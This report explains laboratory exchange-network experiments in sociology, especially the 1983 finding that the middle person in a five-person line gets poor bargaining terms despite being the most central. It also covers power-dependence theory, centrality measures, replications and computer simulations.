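# Exchange-network experiments showing that central positions can lack bargaining power

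## Exchange networks, central positions and dependence

An exchange network is a set of people or organisations in which certain pairs can trade, and one pair's trade affects what other pairs can do. Since the 1970s, sociologists have built small exchange networks in the laboratory to study how a person's position in the network affects the terms they can get. In most of these experiments, two linked people bargain over a pool, which is a fixed number of points (usually 24). They can split the pool any way they like, but neither gets any points from it if they cannot agree. Bargaining power here means the ability to get the larger share of a pool, and researchers measure it by the points a person obtains per deal.

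In 1983, the sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and two colleagues ran an experiment on a network of five people in a line, where each could deal only with the neighbours on either side. The person in the middle did poorly in the deals, while the two people next to the middle did well, even though the middle person had the shortest routes to everyone else and seemed to have the best position. The result went against some thirty years of research in which the person in the middle of a network had appeared to have the most influence.

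### Trades that compete and trades that need each other

In 1972 Emerson drew the distinction that matters most here, and the 1983 experimenters restated it. If an actor A can trade with both B and C, the connection between the two relations is negative when dealing with one partner rules out or reduces dealing with the other. For example, someone with one used car to sell and two interested buyers can sell to only one of them, so the buyers are substitutes from the seller's point of view.

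The connection is positive if dealing with one partner enables or requires dealing with the other. A grocer who buys apples from a farmer and sells them to households needs the farmer's apples to make those sales, and has little reason to buy them if no household will take them. The grocer is a go-between, and losing either partner spoils the business with both.

Both cases are a line of three with A in the middle, so a map of who can deal with whom leaves out something that may decide who gets the better terms. Definitions of positive connection also differ. In *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the laboratory work, Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel call a network positively connected if trade in one relation is independent of trade in another. From here on, this report uses the stricter 1983 definition, which requires one trade to depend on the other taking place.

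### What "central" means

By the late 1970s researchers had proposed many measures of centrality, some so complicated that nobody could say what they measured. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, sorted them into three families and gave each a simple form. All three are based on the intuition that the hub of a star is the most central position possible, but each measures a different distinctive property of the hub.

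Degree is the number of other people with whom a person has a direct link. If a(i,k) is 1 when persons i and k have a link and 0 when they do not, then

degree of k = Σ a(i,k), summed over all other persons i.

Closeness is nearness to everyone. Let d(i,k) be the number of links on the shortest path from i to k. The sum of these distances is small for a central person, so to get a figure that rises with centrality one turns it upside down:

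closeness of k = (n − 1) / Σ d(i,k), where n is the number of people in the network.

A person with a direct link to everybody scores 1, and the score shrinks as the average distance grows.

Betweenness is how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. For each pair i and j, let g(i,j) be the number of shortest paths between them and g(i,j;k) the number of those that run through k. Then

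betweenness of k = Σ g(i,j;k) / g(i,j), summed over all pairs that leave out k.

If the only shortest path between two people runs through k, that pair adds 1. If two paths tie for shortest and only one runs through k, the pair adds a half, since the two people could bypass k without any loss.

Freeman justified all three measures in terms of communication. A person with high degree is involved in much of the communication and has many chances to be active. A person with high betweenness can control what others hear by withholding or distorting messages. High closeness indicates independence, because someone near everyone needs few others to pass messages along, and efficiency, because news from that person spreads fast. All three measures rank the hub of a star highest. In the line of five, the three inner people tie on degree because each has two links, but closeness and betweenness rank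 the middle person highest.

### Why centrality looked like power

The idea goes back to Alex Bavelas, who ran a laboratory for studying group networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1940s. Later work built on an experiment from a doctoral thesis at that laboratory, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949). Leavitt seated 100 MIT undergraduates in groups of five around a partitioned table. Each participant got a card with five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards. The group had to find that symbol by passing written notes through slots, and a problem counted as finished only when all five members had given an answer. Leavitt opened some slots and blocked others to arrange communication in a circle, a line, a Y or a star. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group was given fifteen problems.

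In the line, notes usually travelled inward from both ends to the person in the middle, who worked out the answer and sent it back out. Afterwards the participants said whether their group had had a leader, and who it was. Their answers follow closeness and betweenness down the line:

| Position in the line of five | Degree | Sum of distances to the others | Betweenness | Times named as leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
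| Middle | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Next to the middle | 2 each | 7 each | 3 each | 4 and 2 |
| End | 1 each | 10 each | 0 each | 0 and 0 |

In the star network, all 23 participants who thought their group had a leader named the hub. People in central positions also liked their jobs more than people at the edge did. Leavitt attributed this to the greater independence of central positions. Someone at the end of the line sends a note, waits, and receives an answer that others have worked out.

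Studies outside the laboratory suggested the same conclusion. Freeman mentions a reconstruction of the river routes of twelfth-century central Russia, in which Moscow was a major centre of the transport network long before it became a major city. Mizruchi's review of the field, *Social Network Analysis*, cites work from 1979 in which the more central organisations in a network had better chances of political success. A plausible explanation was that someone who is the only link between two others is a broker and can charge for connecting them.

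The support was weaker than this suggests. Later communication experiments gave confusing and often contradictory results, and Freeman quotes a 1968 summary, according to which the research "has not produced consistent and cumulative results". A more basic problem is that Leavitt's groups were not bargaining. Passing on information does not use it up, so a participant who told one neighbour about a symbol could tell the other too. All five participants also wanted the same thing, so nobody gained by another's loss. Being named as leader of such a group is decent evidence of influence over a joint task, but weak evidence about who would get the larger share of something that two people have to divide. Mizruchi similarly writes that most studies have found some meaningful association between centrality and power, but that the expected association failed to appear in negatively connected networks.

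### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) had already offered an alternative to counting links and paths by arguing that "power is a property of the social relation". It began by criticizing research on community elites, such as Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953), which asked who the powerful people in a town were, ranked them, and called the ranking a power structure. But the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, and these relations need not form a single ranking (X can dominate Y, and Y dominate Z, while Z dominates X). Calling someone powerful is therefore meaningless unless one specifies over whom.

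The theory itself is short. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. It is a potential, so it exists even while A makes no demands. Its source is B's need for A, which Emerson wrote as a pair of equations:

P(ab) = D(ba)

P(ba) = D(ab)

Here P(ab) is A's power over B, and D(ba) is B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much a person wants what the partner can provide, and falls with the availability of the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what the person would have to give up to get it there. For example, a home builder depends more on a loan agent when the builder wants the house more, and less when other agents are more willing to lend. A person's outside option is what they could get from someone else if the present deal fails, and much of the later research amounts to working out how good each position's outside option is.

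Each party depends on the other, so each has power over the other. A's advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A, or P(ab) − P(ba). This difference can be zero even when both have a great deal of power over each other, as when neither can do without the other.

Emerson gave only the direction in which the two determinants affect dependence, left the exact function to experiment, and declined to choose a single way of measuring dependence. Readers of the 1962 paper can therefore often tell who should have the advantage, but not whether 24 points should be split 14 to 10 or 23 to 1.

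In Emerson's own illustration, two children, A and B, are each other's only playmates. They are equally keen to play and settle into taking turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. B still wants to play as much as before and has no one else to play with, but A now depends less on B. Emerson expected A to come slowly to dominate B, without any of the children having to understand why. The same holds between A and C. The example works because the children play in pairs. When A plays with C, A cannot play with B, so the connection between the two relationships is negative.

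A is strong because B and C have no one else to play with. If B and C meet and start to play together, A still has two partners but loses the advantage, because B and C now have an alternative to A and are sometimes busy when A calls. If the three had to pair off once a day, one would still spend the day alone, but it could now be any of them, whereas before it was always B or C. The number of partners someone has is therefore a poor guide to how available those partners are. A partner's availability depends on who else that partner can play with, which in turn depends on the options of people further away, to whom A may have no link.

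Emerson considered another way out for the weaker children. Looking for company, B might befriend a new child, D, and C might befriend another, E, forming a line of five, D–B–A–C–E. A keeps both partners and now stands between four pairs of children instead of one. But B and C each have a new playmate who has no one else to turn to. Emerson noted only that the longer line balances some of the relations in it and not the network as a whole. He did not ask whether A might end up at a disadvantage, a question left until the 1983 experiment.

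According to Emerson, an unequal relation can move back towards balance in four ways. The weaker party can make new friends, or it can want less of what the stronger one offers. The stronger party can want more from the weaker one, for instance because the weaker one grants it status. The stronger party can also lose its alternatives, as happens when B and C deal with A as a single unit. The standard experiment blocks nearly all of these changes so that the effect of the network has time to appear.

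### The standard laboratory procedure

Most later experiments with negotiated deals follow the 1983 design, which Neuhofer and colleagues describe. The experimenters randomly assign participants to positions in the network, so a skilled bargainer is as likely to be at the edge as in the middle. Participants keep their positions throughout. In each round, linked participants exchange offers and counter-offers until they reach a binding agreement or time runs out. Each new round starts with fresh pools, and participants' pay at the end depends on the points they have collected.

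In the basic version, each participant may close one deal per round. This limit makes the connections negative, because an agreement with one neighbour rules out a deal with the other for the rest of the round. It also produces exclusion, since a participant whose possible partners have all dealt with others ends the round with nothing. The pools are equal in size and everyone earns money in the same way, so the first of Emerson's determinants, how much people want what the partner can provide, is roughly the same at every position, while availability differs.

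Experiments differ in how much participants know. In 1983 Cook and colleagues restricted this information so that a preference for fair shares would influence the bargaining less. Many later experimenters told participants the size of the pool, the shape of the network and their own place in it. This difference matters when comparing results, because people who can see that they are getting 20 points out of 24 may feel some pressure to give a few back.

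Two groups did most of the early work on how a network's structure affects bargaining power. Cook, Emerson and Toshio Yamagishi extended power-dependence theory from pairs to whole networks, and looked for the split at which both partners in a deal are equally dependent on each other. David Willer, Barry Markovsky and John Skvoretz developed a rival theory, called network exchange theory, from a critique of that work. They traced differences in power to the risk of being excluded from exchange.

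## The four-person star: a centre that wins

Five years before the experiment with the line of five, Cook and Emerson (1978) compared two four-person networks in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*. In one, the person at the centre did better than the others, as the older research on centrality would suggest.

In the balanced network every deal had the same value, so nobody had better prospects than anybody else. In the unbalanced network, deals with one person, the centre, were worth more than any deal the other three could make among themselves. All four still had the same number of possible partners, but the three outer people could only fall back on poor deals with each other. According to Neuhofer and colleagues' summary, differences in earnings shrank to a very low level in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one, where the centre earned more.

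An invented example shows why. Suppose the centre shares a pool of 24 points with each outer person, and each pair of outer people shares a pool of 6. Once the centre has made a deal with one of the three, the other two can deal only with each other, and an even split gives them 3 points each. An outer person should therefore accept 4 points or more from the centre, which leaves up to 20 for the centre. In the balanced network, where all pools hold 24, a person who asks for 15 is offering 9 to someone who could get 12 elsewhere.

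The participants did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them, but their behaviour still reflected that power. Emerson had expected the same of the child with two playmates.

Cook and Emerson also found that people did not use this power fully. Commitment, the habit of returning to the same partner, restrained them. A centre that always deals with the same outer person gives that person little reason to fear being dropped, and ignores the other two's offers. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments to their partners than men did. Concerns about equity also restrained people, so it matters how much participants know about each other's earnings.

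Later work on commitment suggests when this second restraint should matter. In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon report three laboratory experiments on why people stay with a partner despite attractive alternatives. Their theory is that people deal with each other more when their power is more equal and when both depend heavily on the relation. The repeated deals feel good and lead the two to see themselves as a unit. They then stay together, give each other small gifts and put resources into joint ventures. The experiments supported this theory. If the theory is right, commitment should grow less easily between a strong centre and a weak partner than between equals, so it is probably a weaker restraint in a star than in a balanced network.

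### How missing out turns into power

People can hardly exploit an advantage on purpose if they don't know they have it, so the network must affect the bargaining in some other way. The usual explanation is exclusion. A person who ends a round without a deal offers more in the next round to get one, while a person who got a deal tries to offer slightly less next time. Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, an interactive simulation with pools of 24 points, uses only these two rules to show how differences in power develop.

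The process is easiest to follow in a line of three, B–A–C, where A can close only one deal per round. The rounds below use invented offers. B and C both start by offering A half of the pool. A takes the better offer, or either one if they tie. Whoever misses out then adds 3 points to their offer, and whoever gets the deal takes 1 point off.

| Round | B offers A | C offers A | A deals with | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
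|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | B | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 15 | C | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | B | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | C | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | B | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 19 | C | 19 | 0 | 5 |

If this continues, A gets 23 points in round ten. A's share can't rise further, because a partner who gave A all 24 would have no more than someone left out of a deal. The limit depends on what the partners can get without A, which is zero in this line. In the four-person network with the invented pools, the centre's share would stop rising at 20, because the outer people could get 3 points from each other and would want at least 4 from the centre.

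In this illustration, A never makes a demand and does not need to know that B and C are competing. Real people in A's position do bargain, and because they get a deal every round, they have good reason to keep asking for more. This should make their share rise faster.

The climb in the table also depends on the assumption that people raise their offers more after missing out than they lower them after getting a deal. If missing out added only 1 point to an offer, and success still took 1 point off, the better of the two offers would alternate between 12 and 13 for ever, and A would have to push for more to gain any real advantage.

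### Tests of the process

Theories of power in exchange networks had generally assumed that people raise their demands after a deal and concede more after missing out. *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks* (Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky, 1997) tested both assumptions directly in an experiment and supported them, but the concessions were significantly larger than the increases in demands. This suggests that much of the centre's advantage comes from its partners' fear of ending up with nothing, and less of it from the centre getting greedier.

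Thye and colleagues also found that people with several possible partners clearly tended to ask for more from the one they had just dealt with, but not from those who had missed out. For a person in the middle, this makes it harder to deal with last round's partner again, while the other partner faces no new demand and is already inclined to concede. Deals should then tend to alternate between the two partners, as they do in the table, so that neither feels safe for long. This pattern of demands also discourages commitment, since coming back to the same person means facing a higher demand.

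Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, tested the same assumptions with data from five networks. Participants generally responded in the expected direction, and again their responses to success and to missing out differed in size. But the sizes also depended on participants' experience, their position, and whether the network was strong-power or weak-power. In a strong-power network, some people can never miss out, while each of their partners risks missing out every round and can trade only with people in those safe positions. In a weak-power network the risks also differ, but nobody can play others off against each other without limit.

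If people in different positions react differently to the same outcome, fixed steps like those in the table cannot be the whole explanation, and some participants may be responding to their view of the network as well as to their result in the last round. The two studies give good support for the direction of the process, but much less reason to trust any particular set of step sizes, and therefore any prediction of how fast the centre's share will rise.

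### The three-person line

The line of three is the simplest strong-power network, and it produces some of the most lopsided splits in this research. Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, put the middle person's share at about 23 of 24 points, citing earlier experiments. If the two outer people get the deal equally often, each misses half the rounds, so at that split they each average half a point per round while the middle person gets 23.

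*The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs in Exchange Networks* (Dijkstra, 2007) more cautiously reports that the middle person commonly gets 20 points or more in experiments. In the standard theories, the two outer people outbid each other until the middle person has practically everything. In experiments, however, weak partners in strong-power networks average 2 points or more when they get a deal. A 20-to-4 split is still a very large advantage, but 23 is best read as the upper end of laboratory results.

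The advantage also seems to be smaller when the line of three exists only briefly. Borch and Girard studied longer lines in which two neighbours made a deal early in the round and dropped out, leaving three people who could still bargain. Everyone could see this happen. The middle person in these leftover lines averaged 18.8 points over the last ten rounds, well short of 23. One possible reason is that the outer people had not competed for the same person round after round. But there were only 12 observations, and people who had just been bargaining in a larger network may have brought different expectations.

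Dijkstra's own experiment comes closer to isolating the fear of missing out. It used eight groups of three students, and chips instead of a pool of points. The middle person held 12 red chips, which both outer people valued more than the middle person did, and each outer person had 60 blue chips to pay with. The middle person could sell the red chips only as a single lot, to one buyer, and profited at any price above 12 blue chips. One outer person could profitably pay up to 36 and the other up to 60. If they outbid each other, the one who could pay up to 60 should always win, at a price of at least 36.

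The price rose by about one blue chip per round, but each session had only six rounds, and just 6 of the 44 completed deals reached 36. The average price was 29.6. The less keen buyer, who should never have got the chips, got them 19 times. Dijkstra suggests that six rounds may have been too few for the middle person's power to develop fully, and points to other experiments in which people often chose the less profitable partner. The researchers who ran those experiments attributed those choices to a strong dislike of unequal deals, which fits the restraint Cook and Emerson found in 1978.

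Each group also played six rounds in which the two outer people shared their chips. If one of them bought the red chips, both profited, so neither had reason to fear losing the deal to the other. They could not see each other, which kept them from working out a joint strategy, and the middle person did not know that anything had changed. The average price fell to 23.4 and no longer rose from round to round.

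Eight groups is a small sample, but the comparison is informative because the network was the same both times. The middle person was still the only link between two partners who could not deal with each other, yet much of the advantage disappeared once people no longer lost much by missing out on a deal. By the same reasoning, a centre should lose its advantage if it can make a deal with every partner in each round, or if its partners agree not to outbid each other, and other experiments have tried both conditions.

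### Why these networks could not settle the matter

These results are consistent with the view that power comes from being central. The line of three is a star with only two partners, so the middle person ranks first on degree, closeness and betweenness. The 1978 network is slightly less clear-cut, because Freeman's measures don't account for the value of a link. If the poor links count, all four people rank equally. Without them, the network is a star and the centre ranks first on all three measures.

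Power-dependence theory also predicts that the centre will win, but for a different reason. The centre can replace any partner without losing anything, while a partner who loses the centre is left with a poor deal or none. The outer people in these networks are both far from the middle and short of alternatives, so a result in the centre's favour fits either explanation. Separating the two requires a network in which the most central person has to deal with partners who can turn to someone weaker instead.

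## The five-person line: a centre that loses

Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Yamagishi built such a network for *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983). Five people formed a line:

F1 – E1 – D – E2 – F2

D is in the middle, with an E on each side and an F at each end. Each linked pair in the line had a pool of 24 points. The two Fs could also deal with each other, but for only 8 points. Each person could make only one deal per round, so the connections were negative.

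Apart from the low-value link between the ends, this is the line Emerson imagined in 1962, in which the two lonely children each find a new friend. It also has the same shape as Leavitt's line, where the middle person collected everyone's notes and usually came to be seen as the leader.

### What the two theories predicted

The 24-point links give the same centrality scores as Leavitt's line, with closeness and betweenness highest for D in the middle and lowest for the Fs at the ends. If power follows centrality, D should get a larger share of the points than the Es when they trade, and the Es should get a larger share than the Fs.

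This ranking ignores the link between the Fs. If that link counts like any other, the line becomes a ring in which everyone has two partners, distances that add up to 6 and a betweenness of 1, so centrality predicts no differences. Leaving the link out makes sense because nobody who can get a decent share of 24 points has much use for a share of 8, but Freeman's formulas do not account for the value of a link. The test against centrality would have been cleaner if the network had not included the link.

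Power-dependence theory predicts that the Es will have an advantage over D, and that D will do no better than the Fs. The argument starts at the ends of the line and works inwards.

F1 can split 24 points with E1 or 8 with F2. An even split with F2 would give F1 4 points, so F1 is better off with any deal with E1 that gives F1 more than 4. E1 can also split 24 points with D, and can therefore keep asking F1 for more. F1 has reason to give way until F1's share falls to 4 and E1's rises to 20.

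When E1 bargains with D, E1's outside option is what it can get from F1. If F1 is giving E1 16 points, E1 has no reason to accept 12 from D, so D must offer at least 16. If F1 goes up to 20, D must too. D could turn to E2 instead, but E2 can deal with F2, who is in the same position as F1, so E2 wants as much as E1 does. A second partner would help D only if that partner lacked alternatives.

The Es can't push D any lower than the Fs, even though D has no small pool to fall back on and would rather take 1 point than none. E1's only alternative to a deal with D is a deal with F1, and F1 won't give E1 more than 20 points. D only has to match that offer, so the limit is 20 to 4 in both kinds of deal. The Fs' poor link to each other therefore protects D as well.

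Counting the available deals gives the same ranking. Every 24-point deal needs an E. The two Es can close only one deal each per round, and D, F1 and F2 all want one, so at least one of those three misses out every round. Although D sits between the Es, they have no need to reach each other, so D is just another bidder to them.

The limit of 20 to 4 is less certain than the ranking. F1 can fall back on F2 only while F2 is free. Once F2 has closed a deal with E2, F1 must settle with E1 or get nothing. The order of the deals can also favour an F. If D and E1 close first, E2 has nobody left except F2, while F2 can still turn to F1. The limit is best read as the point towards which many rounds of competition push the splits, and a single deal could fall on either side of it.

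### The experiment

The researchers recruited 100 students and put them in 20 groups of five. Each group bargained for 27 three-minute rounds. Some groups had a high pay incentive and others a low one. The comparison is useful because power in Emerson's sense is a potential, and people may not use it when they have little to gain.

Participants did not know how large the pools were or what the network looked like beyond their own partners. The link between the Fs helped hide the structure. Without it, the people at the ends would have had only one partner and might have guessed they were worse off than the rest.

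Nobody in the 1983 experiment could recognise D as central. This secrecy suited a test of whether the network produces differences in power without anyone understanding it, but it excluded one way centrality might confer power. A central person may be influential partly because others recognise the position and defer to it, as Leavitt's participants did when they named a leader. This limitation matters less now, because the same ranking has since appeared in lines of five whose members could see the whole network.

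### What the Es got

The Es' advantage took time to develop, and it did not appear everywhere at once. When the researchers compared successive blocks of rounds, they found that the Es gained power over the Fs before they gained it over D. By the last block, the Es were taking more than half of the pool, on average, in both kinds of deal:

| Last block of rounds | E's points per deal with D | E's points per deal with F |
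|---|---|---|
| All groups | 15.26 | 16.18 |
| High pay | 17.19 | 16.91 |
| Low pay | 13.32 | about 15.45 |
| Even split | 12 | 12 |
| Theoretical limit | 20 | 20 |

(The low-pay figure for deals with F is a calculation from the other two averages in its column. It assumes that both pay levels count equally, as they evidently do in the column for D.)

The order in which the advantages appeared fits the derivation above. At the start, D and the Es seem equally well placed, because each has two partners with a pool of 24. Only the Fs clearly lack alternatives. An E gains leverage over D only once the Fs begin to make concessions, because D then has to compete with their offers.

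The high-pay groups provide the best evidence against centrality. D, the most central person in the network, kept an average of 6.81 points per deal with an E, about the same as the 7.09 kept by an F at the edge. Both got far less than the Es. The researchers tested for and found no significant difference between D and F in these groups, but this does not show that the two positions are equal. The equal weights in the table imply about ten high-pay groups, and a sample of that size could easily miss a difference of a point or so.

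The low-pay groups are harder to interpret. The Es got 13.32 points from D, not significantly more than the 12 points of an even split. D kept 10.68 points per deal, about two more than an F, although the researchers did not test whether D and F were equal at this pay level. Taken at face value, these results put D roughly level with the Es and ahead of the Fs. This contradicts the claim that D should get more than the Es in their deals, but it doesn't confirm that D is as weak as the Fs.

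The low-pay groups may have been going through the same process more slowly. The Fs had conceded a lot, D had only begun to, and people with little to gain may not have haggled hard enough to get further in 27 rounds. If so, a longer experiment with low pay should end up where the high-pay groups did. Alternatively, people may stop pressing for more once they are doing well enough for the money involved, in which case more rounds would change little. The averages from the last block are consistent with both explanations.

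No position reached the theoretical limit at either pay level. In the high-pay groups, the Es had moved between 60 and 65% of the way from an even split to 20 points. Time and the order of deals within a round may partly explain the shortfall. Concern about fairness is probably not the main reason, since participants did not know the size of the pool. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a later theory by Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt, in which each completed deal changes the options of everyone still bargaining. The theory predicts that people who expect they might lose power this way will settle for more equal splits. For example, an E who holds out for 20 points may find that D has made a deal with the other E, leaving only an F to deal with.

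### Points per deal and total earnings

The figures in the table are points per deal. They exclude rounds in which someone got no deal, so they differ from what participants took home. Later researchers have distinguished between the two. *The South Carolina Network Exchange Datasets* (Skvoretz 2016) describes a decade of experiments at the University of South Carolina, most with pools of 24 points. The main outcomes were the points a position earned in its deals and how often each pair dealt, while participants' pay depended on their total points.

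Total earnings would be a poor measure of bargaining power in the line of five. Suppose everyone always splits the pool evenly, nobody uses the 8-point link, and D, F1 and F2 miss out equally often. Each E gets 12 points every round, while D and the Fs each get 12 points in two rounds out of three, or 8 on average. The Es earn 50% more than the others without ever getting a better split than their partners. An advantage in points per deal is therefore harder for the Es to get, and it is better evidence that the network affects the bargaining itself.

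Points per deal have the opposite fault as a measure of how well off the middle person is, because they ignore how often that person gets no deal. Borch and Girard report figures that allow an estimate. In their line of five, the two ends had no link to each other, so the people next to the middle could always find a partner. About 75% of first deals were between an end person and the neighbour. After such a deal, the other end person and neighbour dealt with each other 58% of the time, which left the middle person with nobody. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the middle person got no deal in about 43% of rounds, compared with about 28% for each end person.

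These rates are very close to those predicted by Noah Friedkin's expected value theory, which calculates each position's chance of getting a deal. It predicted 58% for the middle person and 71% for an end person.

Borch and Girard also measured how the pools were split, which allows a rough estimate of earnings per round. If the split in a first deal does not depend on whether it involves the middle person or an end person, then each of the two strong people averaged about 17.5 points per round, each end person 4.8, and the middle person 3.3. By this estimate, the most central person earned the least. Part of the difference between the middle person and the end people arises because the middle person misses more rounds. The rest comes from rounds in which the middle person deals early with one of the strong people. The other strong person can then deal only with an end person, who no longer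 has a rival and can get a fairly even split.

A model by Skvoretz and Michael Lovaglia gives a plausible explanation for why the middle person misses out more often than the people at the ends. They assume that people prefer to approach partners who are likely to respond, and that a partner with few other options is more likely to do so. An end person has only one neighbour to negotiate with, whereas the middle person divides attention between two. The strong people therefore turn to the ends first. The model predicts that 77% of first deals in the line of five will be with an end person. The observed figure was 74.5%, and none of the three other methods that Borch and Girard tried gave a closer prediction.

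Borch and Girard's own explanation is that people with more links bargain harder. Doing so makes sense if those links lead to weak partners, but in the line of five both of the middle person's partners have someone else to turn to. Borch and Girard suggest that people who can miss out on a deal but believe they are powerful, such as the person in the middle of this line, will probably miss out more often and earn less. If so, looking central could even hurt the person in that position, because it encourages them to hold out for terms that nobody needs to accept.

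These rates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people give way because they miss out on deals. If D missed out more often than the Fs in 1983, as the middle person did in the later experiments, D should have conceded first, but the Fs did. Either D missed out less often in the 1983 network, or people respond to the quality of their alternatives as well as to being left without a deal. The second explanation seems likely to be at least part of the answer, because from the first round an F could compare a large pool with a very small one, while D had two large pools to choose between.

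### Later lines of five and seven

Later experiments have reproduced the main result. In Borch and Girard's line of five, the people next to the middle got an average of 17.5 out of 24 points when they closed the first deal of the round. This is close to what the high-pay Es got in 1983, although participants could now see the whole network and everyone's deals. The result also removes the concern about the 8-point link. Without that link there is no ring, and the middle person ranks first on closeness and betweenness no matter how they are counted, yet the people next to the middle still get most of the points.

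The new experiments show that the strong people depend on the third bidder. When the middle person had already dealt with one of them, the other got 13.9 points from the remaining end person, compared with 17.5 points in first deals, a statistically significant difference. This is one reason their advantage is smaller than that of the middle person in a line of three. There, two people compete for one partner and one of them always misses out, so the competition lasts the whole round. In a line of five, three people compete for two partners, and a single deal can end the competition for the remaining partner.

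Lucas, Younts and colleagues (2001), in *Lines of Power in Exchange Networks*, studied six lines of different lengths, four of them longer than any that researchers had tried before. They designed the experiment to exclude extraneous influences, so that differences in profit would reflect differences in power as clearly as possible. The positions their theory identified as strongest got at least 17 of the 24 points, or about 70%. Borch and Girard cite a figure of about 18 from this work for the five-person line.

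The two later sources are probably not fully independent. Borch and Girard took their data from archives shared by several researchers, including Lucas, so both results may include some of the same groups. Borch and Girard's averages for the line of five also come from only 12 observations. Still, the direction of the result has stayed the same through several changes to the experiment. The 1983 groups knew little about the network and kept their positions throughout. The South Carolina experiments, which used an earlier version of the kind of software that produced Borch and Girard's data, usually moved participants to a new position between periods, so hard bargainers held both strong and weak positions.

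The longer lines are a further test, because the middle person's prospects change as the line grows. In a line of seven, the people at the ends again have only one possible partner, which makes their neighbours strong. The next people inwards are weak because they compete with the ends for those strong partners. The middle person therefore has two weak partners, instead of the two strong ones in the line of five, and should do well again.

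The middle person has the highest closeness and betweenness in each of these lines, and their betweenness rises from 1 in the line of three to 4 in the line of five and 9 in the line of seven. Yet the middle person is strong in the line of three, weak in the line of five, and should be strong again in the line of seven. Their strength depends on whether their partners have somebody weaker to turn to.

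The middle person in the line of seven is not completely safe, however, and gets nothing if both partners deal with their other neighbours. Under expected value theory, the middle person has a 95% chance of getting a deal in each round. Lucas and colleagues found evidence that even a small risk of this kind may reduce the middle person's power.

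## Larger simulated networks and the measures built to predict power

Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi simulated the bargaining on a computer to find out whether the middle person also loses in networks larger than the line of five. They published the results in the same 1983 paper.

The paper also left a practical problem. Finding the strong positions meant following the competition inwards from the edge of the network, which is laborious in a large network. Centrality measures score every position in one calculation, and the researchers called for a more general idea of centrality that would also work for bargaining. They had their own formula, and other researchers proposed two more within five years.

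### Simulated networks of up to 13 people

The simulations covered the 5-person laboratory network and larger networks of 7, 10 and 13 people. In the larger networks, D sat in the middle with links to three Es, and each E was also linked to one, two or three Fs, respectively. The pools and the limit of one deal per round were the same as in the laboratory, with 8-point links between the Fs. If only the 24-point links are counted, D has the highest closeness and betweenness in all four networks.

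The simulated bargainers all followed the same rules. They tried different partners and accepted the better of any two offers. They offered less after a partner accepted and more after a refusal. The researchers simulated each network 50 times.

The Es won in all four. By the end of the runs they were getting close to 20 of the 24 points from both D and the Fs. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, lists the averages over whole runs, which are lower because they include the early rounds:

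| Network | People competing for the Es | E's points per deal with D | E's points per deal with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, simulated | 3 for 2 Es | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7, simulated | 4 for 3 Es | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10, simulated | 7 for 3 Es | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13, simulated | 10 for 3 Es | 19.34 | 20.00 |
| 5, laboratory | 3 for 2 Es | 13.97 | 15.43 |

Among the simulated networks, the Es' averages rise with the competition for deals with them, not with the size of the network. In each round, only one of the four people who want a deal with an E goes without in the seven-person network, compared with seven out of ten in the 13-person network.

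In the seven-person network, D was ahead at first. In the first block of rounds, D kept 13.44 points per deal with the Es, who got 10.56. By the last block, D kept 5.53 and the Es got 18.47. D starts with three partners and each E with two, so D has more chances to find someone who will accept an offer. But one of each E's partners is an F with no other 24-point deal available. As the Fs concede, the Es have less reason to accept D's terms, and all three of D's partners demand more at about the same time.

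Anyone who watched only the first block would have concluded that the central position was the strong one. This could happen with real people too, since the Es in the low-pay laboratory groups had not gained a significant advantage over D when those groups stopped.

### What the simulations can prove

A simulation of this kind works out what a set of assumptions implies. Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Markovsky and colleagues (1996) write in *Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks* that the program is itself the theory, and that running it produces the theory's predictions. The 1983 runs show that a few simple rules are enough to make the Es strong, and that the centre's early lead doesn't stop it from losing power.

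The simulation runs can't prove that people follow those rules. Later experiments by Thye and colleagues and by Skvoretz and Zhang supported the direction of the assumed responses, but not fixed step sizes.

The five-person network was tested with both the program and people. In the simulation, an E got about five points more than an even split from D, averaged over the whole run. In the laboratory, the Es got about two points more. The program correctly predicted which position would have the advantage but overestimated its size, perhaps because simulated bargainers don't get tired of haggling, become attached to a partner or settle for a decent result. The 1983 researchers did not run the larger networks with people, so the ranking of positions in those networks deserves more trust than the exact number of points.

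### What the network loses without a position

The 1983 researchers' own formula measures how much the whole network depends on each position. It takes the largest number of points that everyone together could collect in a round and subtracts the largest number they could collect with that position removed. The researchers called the difference the reduction in maximum flow, and a network is vulnerable at the positions where this reduction is large.

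In the line of five, F1–E1–D–E2–F2, the calculation goes as follows:

- With everyone present, each E can deal with the F next to them, for a total of 48 points. D is left over.
- Without D, the same two deals are still possible, so the total stays at 48.
- Without F1, E1 can deal with D instead, so the total again stays at 48.
- Without E1, only one 24-point deal is possible. If E2 makes it with D, the two Fs can still share their 8 points, for a total of 32.

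Removing an E therefore lowers the network's maximum by 16 points, while removing D or an F doesn't change it. The same is true of the seven-person network, whose maximum falls from 72 points to 56 without one of the Es and doesn't change without D or one of the Fs.

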